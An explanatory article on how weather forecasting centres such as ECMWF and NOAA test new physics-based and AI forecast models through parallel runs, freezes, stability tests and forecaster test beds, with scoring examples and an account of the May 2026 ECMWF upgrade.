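# Staged operational trials for AI in safety-critical public services: what weather forecasting practice offers frontier AI

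## What is a staged operational trial, and why do forecasting centres run them?

A staged operational trial is a series of tests, under increasingly realistic working conditions, that a new system must pass before it takes over a live service. Weather forecasting centres use these trials to replace the computer models behind public forecasts and warnings without interrupting either. The new model runs beside the old one for weeks or months, working forecasters try it, and a senior official then decides whether to switch. The practice is routine. In the United States, the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) run the National Weather Service's models. *Communicating NCEP Model Upgrades* (Klemmer, 2018) reports an average of 25 upgraded models a year, with each upgrade taking up to 15 weeks.

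### How a forecast is made

Every forecast starts with measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 member and co-operating states, receives about 800 million observations a day. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues report in *From space to forecast* that the centre makes about 60 million quality-controlled observations available to its forecasting system, most of them from about 90 satellite instruments.

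Even that many observations leave gaps, especially over the oceans. Forecasters fill these gaps using data assimilation, which takes a recent short-range forecast as a first guess and adjusts it to fit the new measurements. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given time. Britain's Met Office repeats the process every six hours for its global model and every hour for its detailed UK model.

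The forecast model then carries the analysis forward in time. Because small errors in the analysis grow, centres usually run an ensemble, meaning many forecasts from slightly different starting points, and use the spread among them as a measure of the uncertainty. Other programs turn the raw numbers into products: charts, text bulletins, and files of values on a grid that customers' computers can read. A centre's operational suite is the full set of programs that produce its official forecasts on schedule. In a textbook timetable on LibreTexts, observations take a few hours to arrive from around the world, and the assimilation programs run for a few more hours before the forecast can begin.

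Model output then goes to human forecasters. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* advises them to question results from several sources and judge the uncertainty for themselves rather than simply follow the model. One reason is that the assimilation process rejects measurements that contradict the first guess, and near a hurricane it may throw out a buoy reading that the forecaster needs. Forecasters also work between model runs. According to *Numerical weather and wave forecasts*, from Iceland's road administration, Vegagerdin, model output usually changes only every 6 or 12 hours, while the forecaster keeps watch continuously and issues amendments and warnings. National weather services add local observations and their knowledge of the people who will act on the warning.

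Those people work in many fields. *Service Change Notice 19-92* (Craven, 2020) lists aviation, fire weather, water resources and marine services among the programmes that had asked for new products from the National Blend of Models, an American system that merges the output of many models into one forecast. Airports use its visibility and cloud-height guidance in their daily planning. Grid operators need to know how much power wind and solar farms will deliver, and ECMWF (2025) gives wind speed at turbine height and sunlight at the ground as examples of what its forecasts offer the energy sector. Emergency managers have a dedicated weather information network, and the National Weather Service sends them its notices of model changes, as it does other users.

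### Why a better model cannot simply go live

The first obstacle is running time, because forecasts are due at fixed times several times a day and the computers have little spare capacity. At ECMWF in 2018, the main forecasts used about 85% of the usable capacity of one of its two identical computer clusters at the busiest hour. Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues (2018) explain in *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* that the centre had limited the detail of its model so that one cluster could still finish everything on time if the other failed. A more accurate model could be too slow to meet that requirement.

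An upgrade can also break customers' software. By 2018, users were downloading more than 100 terabytes of NCEP model data a day, much of it straight into programs that expect particular file names and layouts. According to Craven's notice, the new version of the National Blend replaced a list of ocean files with a single master file under a different name, reduced the number of ocean forecasts sent by satellite broadcast, and moved the rainfall line in the hourly text bulletin. A program that finds rainfall by its position in the bulletin would then read the wrong number, quite possibly without any error message. Other models use the output too. When NCEP upgraded the American global model in July 2017, its developers had to rework a regional model that takes the weather at its edges from the global one.

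A change can also improve the average forecast while making forecasts of dangerous weather worse. The way centres score forecasts helps explain how this happens.

### Verification

Verification means scoring forecasts against what happened. Two of the most common scores are bias and root-mean-square error. Bias is the average error, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, so it shows whether temperature forecasts run too warm or too cold. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so a poor model can have a bias of zero. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring prevents errors from cancelling and gives large errors extra weight.

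This example uses three invented night-time temperatures, in degrees Celsius, with forecasts from the incumbent (the system now in service) and the candidate (the system developers propose as a replacement or addition).

| Night | Observed | Incumbent | Error | Candidate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 | +2 | 8 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 7 | +2 | 5 | 0 |
| Wednesday | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | +2 |

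The incumbent's bias is (2 + 2 − 1) / 3 = +1.0 degrees, and its root-mean-square error is √((4 + 4 + 1) / 3), or about 1.7 degrees. The candidate's bias is (0 + 0 + 2) / 3, or about +0.7 degrees, and its root-mean-square error is √(4 / 3), or about 1.2 degrees. The candidate is better on both scores, but it missed the only frost of the week, which the incumbent had forecast. A road crew that relied on the candidate would have left the roads untreated.

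Three nights are too few to judge a model, but a sample of thousands can mislead in the same way. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group of verification specialists, warns that pooled scores lean towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather, and recommends splitting results by season, region and intensity. Root-mean-square error also has a weakness that meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast that puts a sharp storm slightly in the wrong place is penalised for a large error twice, once where it put the storm and once where the storm was. A blurred forecast with no distinct storm can score better, though a forecaster would learn less from it.

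The problem still arises. In December 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service, brought into service a global AI weather model whose hurricane tracks were markedly better than those of its physics-based model. NOAA's accounts differ on how well the AI model forecasts hurricane intensity, which matters at least as much to people on the coast. In its announcement, published by WeatherNation as *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the agency acknowledged that the intensity forecasts were worse. In NOAA's *Change Log*, the developers rate them as comparable with the physics-based model's after two changes to improve them, one of which was meant to overcome the double penalty.

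Researchers disagree about extremes more widely. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI models were worse than physics-based ones at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, whereas Olivetti and Messori had found in 2024 that AI models did slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares these results and argues that a model's performance depends on the data, the task, the score and how the comparison is set up. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), AI models that give probabilities missed far fewer heat records than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, though at the highest temperatures the ranking could change depending on which dataset was used as the truth. If the choice of score can change which model ranks first,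 a centre should decide how it will judge a candidate before it sees the results.

### One upgrade from start to finish

Suppose the candidate in the table belongs to a small national weather service, and that it did better than the incumbent when tested on all of last year's weather. The developers freeze its code and begin a parallel run, in which both models receive the same live observations but only the incumbent's output is official. (Engineers in other fields call this shadow mode when they record the new system's output without acting on it, and in medicine it is called a silent trial.) After two months the service has a scorecard, a table showing whether the candidate beats the incumbent for many variables, regions and lead times (how far ahead the forecast is for), and the candidate does better in nearly every entry.

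Meanwhile, a dozen forecasters spend a week with it in a test bed, a facility where developers and working forecasters try new tools together under realistic conditions. They notice that its temperature forecasts for valleys are too high on clear, still nights. Such nights are rare, so the error had barely affected the averages. The developers correct it, repeat the comparison and freeze the result as the release candidate, the version that will go live unchanged if it passes the remaining tests.

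In the stability test that follows, the release candidate must run reliably and on time on the production computers for 30 days. On day 12 a satellite file arrives incomplete and the program crashes. The programmers fix it and the count restarts from day one. After 30 days without a failure, the director checks the go/no-go criteria, the conditions the service set beforehand for deciding whether to switch. They require that forecasts of frost and gales are no less accurate, that no product arrives more than five minutes later than before, and that every dependent program still works. The candidate meets them all, but a gale is approaching on the morning of the switch, so the service waits until it has passed. After the switch, the service keeps the incumbent ready for a while in case it needs a rollback, a return to the earlier version.

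Much of this story comes from real rules. NCEP's *Environmental Equivalence 2 (EE2) Consolidated Document* (2018) requires a scientific evaluation of at least 30 days on a frozen version, followed by a 30-day stability test that restarts after any problem, including one in another program that uses the model's output. The NCEP director must approve any change that would make products arrive more than five minutes later than they do now. The National Blend upgrade of 2020 failed its stability test when the system could not pack its data on low-level wind shear, a hazard to aircraft. Craven reported that the programmers had found the coding error and that the 30 days had begun again on 10 January. *Service Change Notice 21-20* (Farrar, 2021) postponed a change to the global model to 22 March because of a Critical Weather Day, the National Weather Service's term for a day on which it avoids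 such changes. NOAA has separate test beds for aviation, hurricanes, fire weather and several other subjects, along with operational proving grounds for the last checks before deployment.

Real decisions are less clear-cut than the one in the invented example. Buizza and colleagues describe acceptance at ECMWF as a judgement that balances many considerations, and the centre may adopt a version with little or no gain in accuracy if it prepares for later improvements.

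### Weather models and frontier AI

A physics-based model calculates the coming weather from equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air. An AI weather model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. ECMWF began running its first operational AI model alongside its physics-based system on 25 February 2025. It reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. NOAA's AI model needs 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart for a 16-day forecast, according to *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*, a CBS News report. A National Weather Service spokesperson told CBS News that the agency did not intend the new models to replace the old ones.

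AI and physics-based weather models are still closely related. The AI models that ECMWF and NOAA put into service were trained largely on analyses that physics-based systems had helped to produce, and ECMWF's AI model starts each forecast from the same analysis as its physics-based model. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system, now running in real time, that does not use an analysis. More importantly, both kinds of model produce the same kind of output, which is a temperature, wind speed or rainfall amount for a stated place and time. Centres can check these forecasts against the observed weather within days and use the same scorecard for both.

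Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models, including agents, which take actions through software. Unlike a weather model, one such model may draft a hospital letter, write control software for a pumping station and answer an emergency planner's questions within the same hour. Much of its output cannot be checked against a single correct answer the next morning, as a forecast can. And while a forecast of rain does not affect the rain, an agent's actions can change the situation it is working in.

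Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, health and emergency communications whose failure endangers the public. Most of these systems already use weather forecasts, and forecasting centres have long let the people who depend on those forecasts see how their models change. In *Scheduled Operational Changes and Upgrades*, Darling (2009) promised test data six weeks before each American model change and invited outsiders to comment on it. NCEP keeps a public, dated list of its model changes. The National Hurricane Center reports every year on the accuracy of its own forecasts and of the models behind them. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) gave early results from the latest report in *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview*. Frontier AI is now entering services where a mistake can do comparable harm, but it lacks some of the properties that make a weather model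 easy to test, so it is unclear how much of the forecasters' method would still work there.

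## How does a new forecast model reach the point of running beside the old one?

At ECMWF, the parallel run comes near the end of a process that takes 9 to 12 months. The centre calls its physics-based forecasting software the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and each new version a cycle. A cycle combines about 100 separate changes, which might include a new way of representing clouds or better use of data from one satellite. The centre tests these changes separately, merges them in steps, and only then runs the result beside the current version (Buizza et al., 2018). Buizza and colleagues divided the process into three phases, called alpha, beta and release candidate. ECMWF used the same three phases for the upgrade that went live on 12 May 2026.

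### From about 100 changes to one candidate

The alpha phase consists of research experiments and has five stages. In the beta and release-candidate phases, the candidate runs in parallel with the operational suite. The lengths below were typical in 2018.

| Stage | What runs | On which weather | Usual length | Who may change the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0 | One change | The developer's choice | Not fixed | The developer |
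| Alpha 1a | One change, against a control | Latest summer and winter | 2 months, including 1b | The developer |
| Alpha 1b | Ten or fewer groups of changes | Three months each of summer and winter | See 1a | The teams merging each group |
| Alpha 2 | The merged cycle as it grows | Same two seasons; ensemble also through a year | 2 months | Staff merging the changes a working group accepts |
| Alpha 3 | The whole cycle at full resolution | A summer and a winter | 2 months | Developers, to correct faults |
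| Beta | The whole cycle beside the incumbent | Recent and live weather | 2 months | Staff, for a few documented corrections |
| Release candidate | The frozen cycle beside the incumbent | Live weather | 1 month, or 3 for a high-impact change | Nobody, if the forecasts would change |

A change begins with one scientist or a small team working on a separate copy of the code. Since autumn 2017, developers have also had automatic checks that run the model for a few time steps on a very coarse grid and finish in seconds. The checks catch programming errors but cannot show whether forecasts improve. Developers must also report how much computer time their change will need. If it needs more than planned, they must offset the increase or persuade an evaluation board to accept it.

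Formal comparison starts once ECMWF has fixed the content of the previous cycle, which is still several months from going live. The centre runs control experiments, meaning forecasts without the new changes, for the most recent summer and winter. Developers then rerun the same periods with their change added. Because the weather has already happened, they can score the results at once. Early experiments may cover only a month or two, but developers must test every change over at least one summer and one winter before it is accepted, and over a spring as well if it affects melting snow.

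Two changes that each improve the forecast can make it worse when combined. Suppose the model forecasts nights that are too warm, and two teams each correct this in a different part of the code. With both corrections, the forecast nights may be too cold. ECMWF therefore combines the changes into ten or fewer groups by theme and looks for such interactions within each group. These tests normally use a coarse grid. If a change is likely to behave differently on the operational grid, or to increase the computing required by more than about 2%, ECMWF also tests it at full resolution.

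A handover deadline follows, after which ECMWF builds the cycle in a series of increasingly complete versions and tests each one against the controls. An Implementation Working Group decides which changes are ready and in what order to merge them. Buizza, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The ECMWF research to operations (R2O) process*, reported that the group had one chair from the research department and one from the forecast department. They also explained that merging in steps leaves developers with fewer changes to check when scores drop from one version to the next.

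In the last research stage, the complete candidate model runs at the resolution it will use in service. In 2018 that meant a grid spacing of about 9 km for the main single forecast and 18 km for the 51-member ensemble. ECMWF also has to run the new model on dates from earlier years, because some of its products, such as an index of how extreme the coming weather is, compare each forecast with what the same model would have predicted at that time of year in the past. Using the old model's past forecasts would make the comparison misleading.

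### Why the cheap tests come first

ECMWF does not have the computing power to test every idea at full resolution. Buizza and colleagues compared the node-hours used by each kind of research run with those used by the part of the operational suite that does the same job. A node-hour is one hour's work by one of the supercomputer's nodes.

| Research run | Alpha stages | Node-hours per day of forecasts | Operational equivalent | Share |
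|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast, coarse grid | 0–2 | 88 | 1,303 | 7% |
| 21-member ensemble, coarse grid | 0–2 | 485 | 5,277 | 9% |
| Single forecast, full resolution | 3 | 759 | 1,303 | 58% |
| 51-member ensemble, full resolution | 3 | 4,838 | 5,277 | 92% |

Even at full resolution, a research run uses fewer computing resources than an operational run. Nobody is waiting for the forecast, so the computer can produce it more slowly and efficiently.

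The figure for the full-resolution ensemble is an estimate, and the way Buizza and colleagues made it shows why resolution is so expensive. They scaled up the cost of the cheaper ensemble:

485 × (51 / 21) × (639 / 399)³ ≈ 4,838

The ratio 51/21 accounts for the extra ensemble members. The numbers 639 and 399 give the horizontal detail each version can represent. Finer detail requires more grid points from north to south and from east to west, and usually shorter time steps, so the ratio 639/399 is cubed. By this rule, doubling the detail multiplies the computation by eight.

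ECMWF further reduces the computing needed by starting a test ensemble forecast every eight days instead of twice a day, so a year of tests needs only a sixteenth as many forecasts. Scientists can then test each change on more independent weather situations. They need large samples because confirming a half-percent difference in a score can take six months of forecasts.

The disadvantage, which Buizza and colleagues acknowledge, is that some faults appear only at full resolution. By then the centre has merged about 100 changes, so the one responsible is much harder to find. Something similar happened with Cycle 43r3. Tests of the complete candidate revealed problems in December 2016 and January 2017, and ECMWF had to revise changes it had already merged. The cycle went live on 11 July 2017, about three months late. In their 2017 account, Buizza and colleagues took the episode as a sign that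 the process was working, since ECMWF had solved the problems before the switch, but they also wanted more testing at earlier stages. They did not say whether the coarse grid had hidden these faults or the merging had created them.

Lower-resolution tests can also make the opposite mistake and reject a change that would have helped at full resolution. This mistake would be hard to notice because the change would not be tested further. ECMWF's evidence that its lower-resolution tests were good enough was indirect. Its forecasts had continued to improve and still led the world, but this could be true even if the tests had rejected some useful changes. Early tests had also concentrated on the single forecast, although ECMWF's strategy now gave more weight to ensembles. A change that helps one does not always help the other. ECMWF added ensemble controls to the early stages only with Cycle 46r1,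 the version under development in 2018.

ECMWF develops its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in a similar order. For the first operational version, the developers trained trial models at a grid spacing of about one degree (roughly 110 km at the equator). They retrained the most promising ones at about 30 km and chose the final candidate after stricter validation, according to slides from ECMWF (2026).

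### Reproducing the research result bit for bit

After the full-resolution tests, ECMWF declares the cycle ready, and the forecast department takes over from the research department. Until then, the cycle has run only in research experiments. Staff now set it up as an e-suite (experimental suite), a copy of the whole forecast production system running the new cycle. A wrong setting or an out-of-date file could make the model in the e-suite slightly different from the one the researchers tested.

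To rule this out, ECMWF requires the e-suite to be bit-identical to the full-resolution research experiment, meaning that both must produce the same numbers down to the last binary digit. Buizza and colleagues report that this takes significant effort.

A looser standard would be hard to apply because small differences grow as a forecast runs. Two runs that differ only in the last digit of one temperature may put a storm in different places after a week or two, and a serious mistake in the set-up could produce similar differences. Staff who allowed small mismatches would have to judge which were harmless. If they expect an exact match, they know to investigate any difference.

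Once the e-suite matches the researchers' version, the months of research results count as evidence about the e-suite as well. But the match shows only that the copy is faithful, so any error in the researchers' version is now in the e-suite too.

The research experiment also gives the forecasting system's error estimates time to settle. The system updates these estimates, which cover its own errors and the biases in satellite measurements, as it assimilates observations. An e-suite that continues from the research experiment starts with the settled estimates.

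During the beta phase, users receive part of the e-suite's data so that they can start adapting their software. ECMWF asks them not to rely on it yet, because there may still be restarts and a few corrections that alter the forecasts. A team in the forecast department evaluates the candidate independently of its developers. The analysts who monitor the official forecasts also look at the e-suite's and note any differences in their daily report. Parallel tests can still reveal mistakes at this late stage, as when ECMWF tested the e-suite of an earlier cycle, 47r1, and discovered a bug in the calculation of certain quantities related to wind shear.

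### The freeze

The release-candidate phase begins when ECMWF freezes the suite. From then on, nobody may make a change that alters the model's results, but they may still make repairs that do not affect the forecasts, such as correcting how the system delivers files. Users now have access to all the data in real time or close to it.

The freeze keeps earlier test results valid. If developers kept improving the candidate, each improvement would produce a model that nobody had fully tested, and users would be checking their software against output that might change the following week. On its testing page for Cycle 50r1, ECMWF (2026) warned users to be careful with archived test data from before this phase, because the data might contain errors that ECMWF had since fixed. The drawback of the freeze is that developers who find a worthwhile improvement after it begins must hold it back for a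 later cycle.

### The joint upgrade of May 2026

On 12 May 2026 ECMWF replaced IFS Cycle 49r1 with Cycle 50r1. On the same day it moved both of its operational AI models to version 2: AIFS Single, which makes one forecast, and AIFS ENS, which makes an ensemble.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | ECMWF declares Cycle 50r1 ready for implementation and tells users; the beta phase follows |
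| 19 February 2026 | Release-candidate phase begins for the IFS |
| 26 February and 12 March | Webinars on the new forecasts and on how to test the data |
| 14 April | Release-candidate phase begins for the AI models |
| 30 April | ECMWF freezes users' data settings |
| 12 May | The new systems take over with the 06 UTC forecast run |
| 13 May | Users can change their settings again |

The beta phase lasted about five months, whereas in 2018 the usual length was two. In December, ECMWF's *Data Support News* (2025) still gave late January as the expected start of the release-candidate phase. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) used the parallel forecasts to show how each cycle had forecast the wind and waves off Sicily during Storm Harry in January, and how quickly sea ice had formed in each cycle's forecasts for the Baltic that winter.

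The AI models had to switch versions on the same day as the IFS because they depend on its analysis. Cycle 50r1 made this analysis more accurate, yet the existing AI models produced worse forecasts from it. In slides for users, ECMWF (2026) called this an "unexpected adverse reaction". Those models were trained on analyses from earlier cycles, and the new analyses had different characteristics, particularly over sea ice. If ECMWF had tested only the IFS candidate, it would have seen the better analysis but missed the worse AI forecasts.

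The remedy was further training, as Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. They had five months of data from early versions of the new cycle, and first tried using it alone in the final stage of training. The model either fitted the small sample too closely or failed to pick up the new behaviour, depending on how fast they let it learn. Mixing in older operational data worked better. With the new analysis as its starting point, version 2 made better forecasts than version 1.1, although it had not fully adjusted to the new temperatures near the Arctic surface.

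This tied the AI timetable to the IFS timetable, because the developers could not adapt the AI models until the new IFS cycle had produced enough training data. ECMWF told users that it could upgrade the AI models between IFS cycles, but that a new IFS cycle would very probably require a new AI version at the same time. It is researching AI systems that work directly from observations, partly to remove this dependence.

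The release-candidate phase lasted 82 days for the IFS and 28 days for the AI models. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues, 2026) gives the planned lengths as about three months for the IFS and about one working month for the AI models, but does not explain the difference. The AI phase was planned to start in late March but began on 14 April.

### What the users had to do

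Cycle 50r1 required many users to change their software even if they had no interest in the new science. One reason was a change to the control forecast, the ensemble member that starts from the analysis without added variation. Since November 2024 this had been computationally identical to ECMWF's main single forecast, and the new cycle produced the forecast only once and delivered it in a different file. Under the older naming system, the file name now began with B1D instead of B1E, so a program looking for the old name would not find the file.

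ECMWF set up a separate feed of test data so that users could discover such problems in advance. File names carried a version number, 80 for the new IFS cycle and 105 for the new AI models, so that nobody would mistake the test files for official forecasts. The centre prohibited operational use of the test data and asked users not to post it on social media. To protect the network, it sent test files between official deliveries, and they could arrive up to two days late. Users on the ordinary feed could therefore check that their programs read the new files correctly, but could not practise with files arriving at their normal times.

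Each user's selection of data (which variables, for which area and at what times) is called a feed. When users with access to the test system were satisfied with a feed, they turned on a switch marked "Ready to Migrate", and on 12 May the settings they had tested became official. ECMWF's support staff turned on the switch for customers with more basic contracts, after sending them a batch of files to check. ECMWF had introduced the switch as a temporary feature for Cycle 48r1.

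Users could not block the upgrade by leaving the switch off. ECMWF kept their existing settings, made only the changes that the new cycle required, and went ahead. Altintas and colleagues warned that users who had not tested their feeds might find files missing. One slow customer could not delay everyone else, but customers had to find out for themselves whether their systems could handle the upgrade.

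In the last days before the upgrade, ECMWF froze these settings as well, in both the official and the test systems. Altintas and colleagues had told users to expect a freeze of one week. It actually began on 30 April, as ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026) reminded them, and lasted until the day after the switch. This shortened an already short trial of the AI models. Representative test data had been available only since 14 April, so users had 16 days to examine the new AI output while they could still adjust their settings.

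The test data differed from the final service in some ways. Early AI files included snow depth, which ECMWF dropped from version 2 because it had not resolved some problems in time. For the new AI ensemble, post-processed products, such as the average of all the ensemble members, were not yet available for testing (ECMWF, 2026).

After the switch, a user reported in ECMWF's forum thread *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (2026) that he could not retrieve the average temperature from the AI ensemble. ECMWF found that the ensemble averages were missing for all times more than 240 hours ahead, and it regenerated them. Another user reported in the same thread that the AI model's map grid now started at a different longitude. ECMWF explained there that the shift was an unintended side effect of the implementation, and it corrected the grid from the 06 UTC run on 13 May. Neither fault made the forecast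 less accurate, but either could have disrupted a customer's program.

ECMWF plans a six-month release-candidate phase for its next cycle, 50r2, twice as long as the one for 50r1, even though it describes the new cycle as meteorologically neutral. The main change is that all forecast data will move to a newer file format, GRIB2. The longer test phase is meant to give users time to switch, according to ECMWF's *Upcoming IFS and AIFS changes with user impacts*.

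## What do test beds find that forecast scores miss?

A parallel run gives developers the candidate's scores and lets customers check their software, but it doesn't show how well a forecaster can use the new output when storms are forming and a warning may be due within minutes. In a test bed, working forecasters try the output, often under a deadline, and developers learn whether forecasters have time to use it, whether it fits the decisions they have to make, and whether its errors are likely to mislead them.

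In spring 2024, forecasters tried a tool that suggests where the Storm Prediction Center, the National Weather Service's office for severe-storm forecasts, may need to issue a watch. A watch tells the public that conditions favour tornadoes or severe thunderstorms over the next few hours. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2024* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2024) reports a median rating of 7 out of 10 for the timing and placing of the suggested watches, and operational forecasters found the tool a useful first summary. But the areas were often too large and the watches sometimes too early. Part of the reason may be that the developers aimed for up to three hours' notice before the first severe weather, which is generally more than the Storm Prediction Center aims for. An accuracy score would have counted the early watches as errors without identifying this difference in aims.

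The tool also tended to produce tornado watches. For the evening of 9 May it produced mostly tornado watches, in a continuous belt from central Texas to central Alabama. The Storm Prediction Center issued mostly thunderstorm watches, and the vast majority of the storms produced no tornado. Participants gave the tool a median rating of only 5 for matching the official watch type.

### NOAA's nine readiness levels

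NOAA grades its research projects on a nine-level scale, adapted from one NASA developed, so that managers in different fields can compare how mature their projects are. The definitions below come from NOAA's *NAO 216-105B Procedural Handbook* (2017).

| Level | Stage | What NOAA expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic research | Better understanding, with no specific product in mind |
| 2 | Applied research | Work directed at a specific need |
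| 3 | Proof of concept | Growing involvement of future users, and a first outline of how they would use the tool |
| 4 | Validation in the laboratory | A business case that includes the cost of running the tool |
| 5 | Validation in a relevant environment | A prototype that meets performance targets set beforehand |
| 6 | Demonstration in a test environment | A prototype that works with critical parts of the real workplace |
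| 7 | Demonstration in near-real conditions | All components working together |
| 8 | Testing in the user's own environment | Training and documentation complete, and the operator's approval |
| 9 | Routine use | Continued small improvements |

Projects use test beds mainly at levels 6 and 7. At level 6 a project often needs one for access to realistic working conditions, while at level 7 a test bed is useful but not compulsory. The last checks before deployment, which NOAA leaves to its operational proving grounds, fit level 8 best. The names don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of facility, though, since one proving ground for satellite products holds its demonstrations inside a test bed. Lapenta (2018), in *What Does a Successful NOAA Testbed Look Like from an Operational Perspective?*, noted that NOAA's dozen test beds at the time each worked differently.

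A project's level is that of its least mature component. If developers combine two finished commercial products with new software that is only at level 4, the whole project is at level 4. Projects can also skip levels, and NOAA expects some to fail.

### A day at the Spring Forecasting Experiment

The best-known American test-bed exercise is the Spring Forecasting Experiment, which the Storm Prediction Center and the National Severe Storms Laboratory run at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma. It has taken place every year since 2000, at the height of the severe-storm season. The 2024 experiment ran from 29 April to 31 May with more than 160 participants, 68 of them online. Researchers, model developers, university staff and graduate students took part alongside forecasters, so the average rating included their opinions too.

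Mondays began with training. From Tuesday to Friday, the day opened with a review of the previous day's storms. At 9 a.m., three groups began comparing the previous day's forecasts with radar images, storm reports and official warnings. Participants filled in their surveys individually before discussing them, which reduced the chance that a confident colleague would sway the ratings.

At 11 a.m. everyone heard a briefing on the current weather, and the groups then forecast the next one to four days. The work was faster in the afternoon, when some participants had to estimate the chances of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind for each of the next two hours. Their first forecasts, due at 3 p.m., covered 3 to 5 p.m., and updates were due an hour later.

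In one of the morning comparisons, participants judged five models detailed enough to simulate individual storms. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their positions on the screen every day, so that nobody could learn which panel belonged to which model. They revealed the names after everyone had submitted a survey. For the structure, evolution, location and timing of storms on the first day of the forecast, participants gave these average ratings out of 10:

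| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), in operational use | 6.7 |
| National Severe Storms Laboratory's experimental model | 6.3 |
| Rapid Refresh Forecast System, which NOAA planned to introduce | 5.5 |
| NASA's experimental model | 5.2 |
| Experimental model from NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory | 4.9 |

The difference between the top two models was not statistically significant, but the HRRR was significantly better than the other three. Objective scores against radar gave almost the same order, with the HRRR first, the severe-storms laboratory's model close behind, the next two about level, and the same model last.

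### Missed storms and false alarms

The forecasters explained in their comments why they preferred some models. The two they rated highest predicted too many strong storms, and two of the others predicted too few. Clark and colleagues point out that model developers often try to predict storms exactly as often as they occur, whereas forecasters of dangerous weather care more about not missing any. These invented results show how two models can have the same overall score even though one misses more storms.

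| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Storms observed | 100 | 100 |
| Storms correctly forecast (hits) | 75 | 60 |
| Storms missed | 25 | 40 |
| False alarms | 75 | 40 |
| Probability of detection: hits / observed | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Frequency bias: forecast / observed | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Critical success index: hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

A developer who wanted a frequency bias of 1 would choose B. Many severe-storm forecasters would choose A, because it misses 25 storms instead of 40. Whether A is the better choice depends on how much harm its extra false alarms do, which neither the ratings nor the scores measure.

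Objective scores can also help correct forecasters' judgements. In another 2024 comparison, participants rated one experimental ensemble noticeably lower than the others. The organisers had used the wrong threshold to convert its output into probabilities, so the probabilities participants saw were too low. Objective scores for a different quantity, radar reflectivity, indicated that the ensemble was about as good as the others.

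### AI models with and without their names

The 2024 experiment was the first to include global AI weather models. These models often beat ECMWF's physics-based system on the usual scores, but no one had yet tested them in real time in operational forecasting. Participants compared seven-day forecasts from three of them with those of the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's physics-based global model. They looked mainly at the pressure pattern and winds about 5.5 km up, which steer weather systems and help determine where storms form.

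The GFS averaged 6.5, Google's GraphCast 5.8, Huawei's Pangu-Weather 5.4 and NVIDIA's FourCastNet v2 5.1. Only GraphCast's score was statistically indistinguishable from the GFS's. Participants found that the AI models often predicted the large-scale pattern well but smoothed away weak troughs, the small dips in the upper-level flow that can set off storms. The smoothing mattered more in the second half of the experiment, when the weather depended more on such features.

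GraphCast, the only one of the three that forecast rainfall, had the same fault in its rainfall forecasts. It spread the rain too widely and missed areas of heavy rain. At seven days the GFS often put heavy rain in the wrong place, which the double penalty counts against it twice, but forecasters rated it significantly higher because it at least alerted them to the possibility. The AI models also had fewer vertical levels and often missed capping inversions, layers of warm air that can prevent storms from forming.

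The comparison may have favoured the GFS. Participants judged the pressure and wind forecasts against the GFS's own analysis, though they compared the rainfall forecasts with observed rainfall. Clark and colleagues also do not mention hiding the models' names in this part of the experiment.

A year later the result was very different. *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators* (Harrison, Supinie and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of five AI models with their names hidden. Among forecasts that started from GFS data, participants rated every AI model except Aurora above the GFS, and Pangu-Weather came first. Among forecasts from ECMWF data, ECMWF's AIFS came first and most of the others were close to the physics-based model. GraphCast also did better with ECMWF data than with GFS data, because its jet streams tended to be weaker when it started from GFS data.

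Participants had therefore gone from ranking GraphCast and Pangu-Weather below the GFS to ranking them above it. The choice of analysis cannot explain the change, because participants again judged the GFS-based forecasts against the GFS analysis. Hiding the models' names may have contributed, but the weather and the set of models had changed too. The complaint about smoothness was more consistent than the ranking. Participants made it again in 2025 about Aurora, which often forecast very weak winds.

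The 2025 programme also included an AI ensemble and WoFSCast, an AI model trained to reproduce NOAA's short-range storm forecasts with a fraction of the computing power. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2025) lists five AI evaluations, up from two the year before.

### Does a new tool improve the human forecast?

The 2024 organisers used the afternoon forecasts to test whether a model's output would help anyone, because rating the output the next morning does not show this. One group could see WoFS-PHI, a machine-learning tool that combines a short-range storm ensemble with a system that estimates severe-weather probabilities from current observations. The other group could not, but both could use all the other guidance. Participants rated the resulting forecasts the following day.

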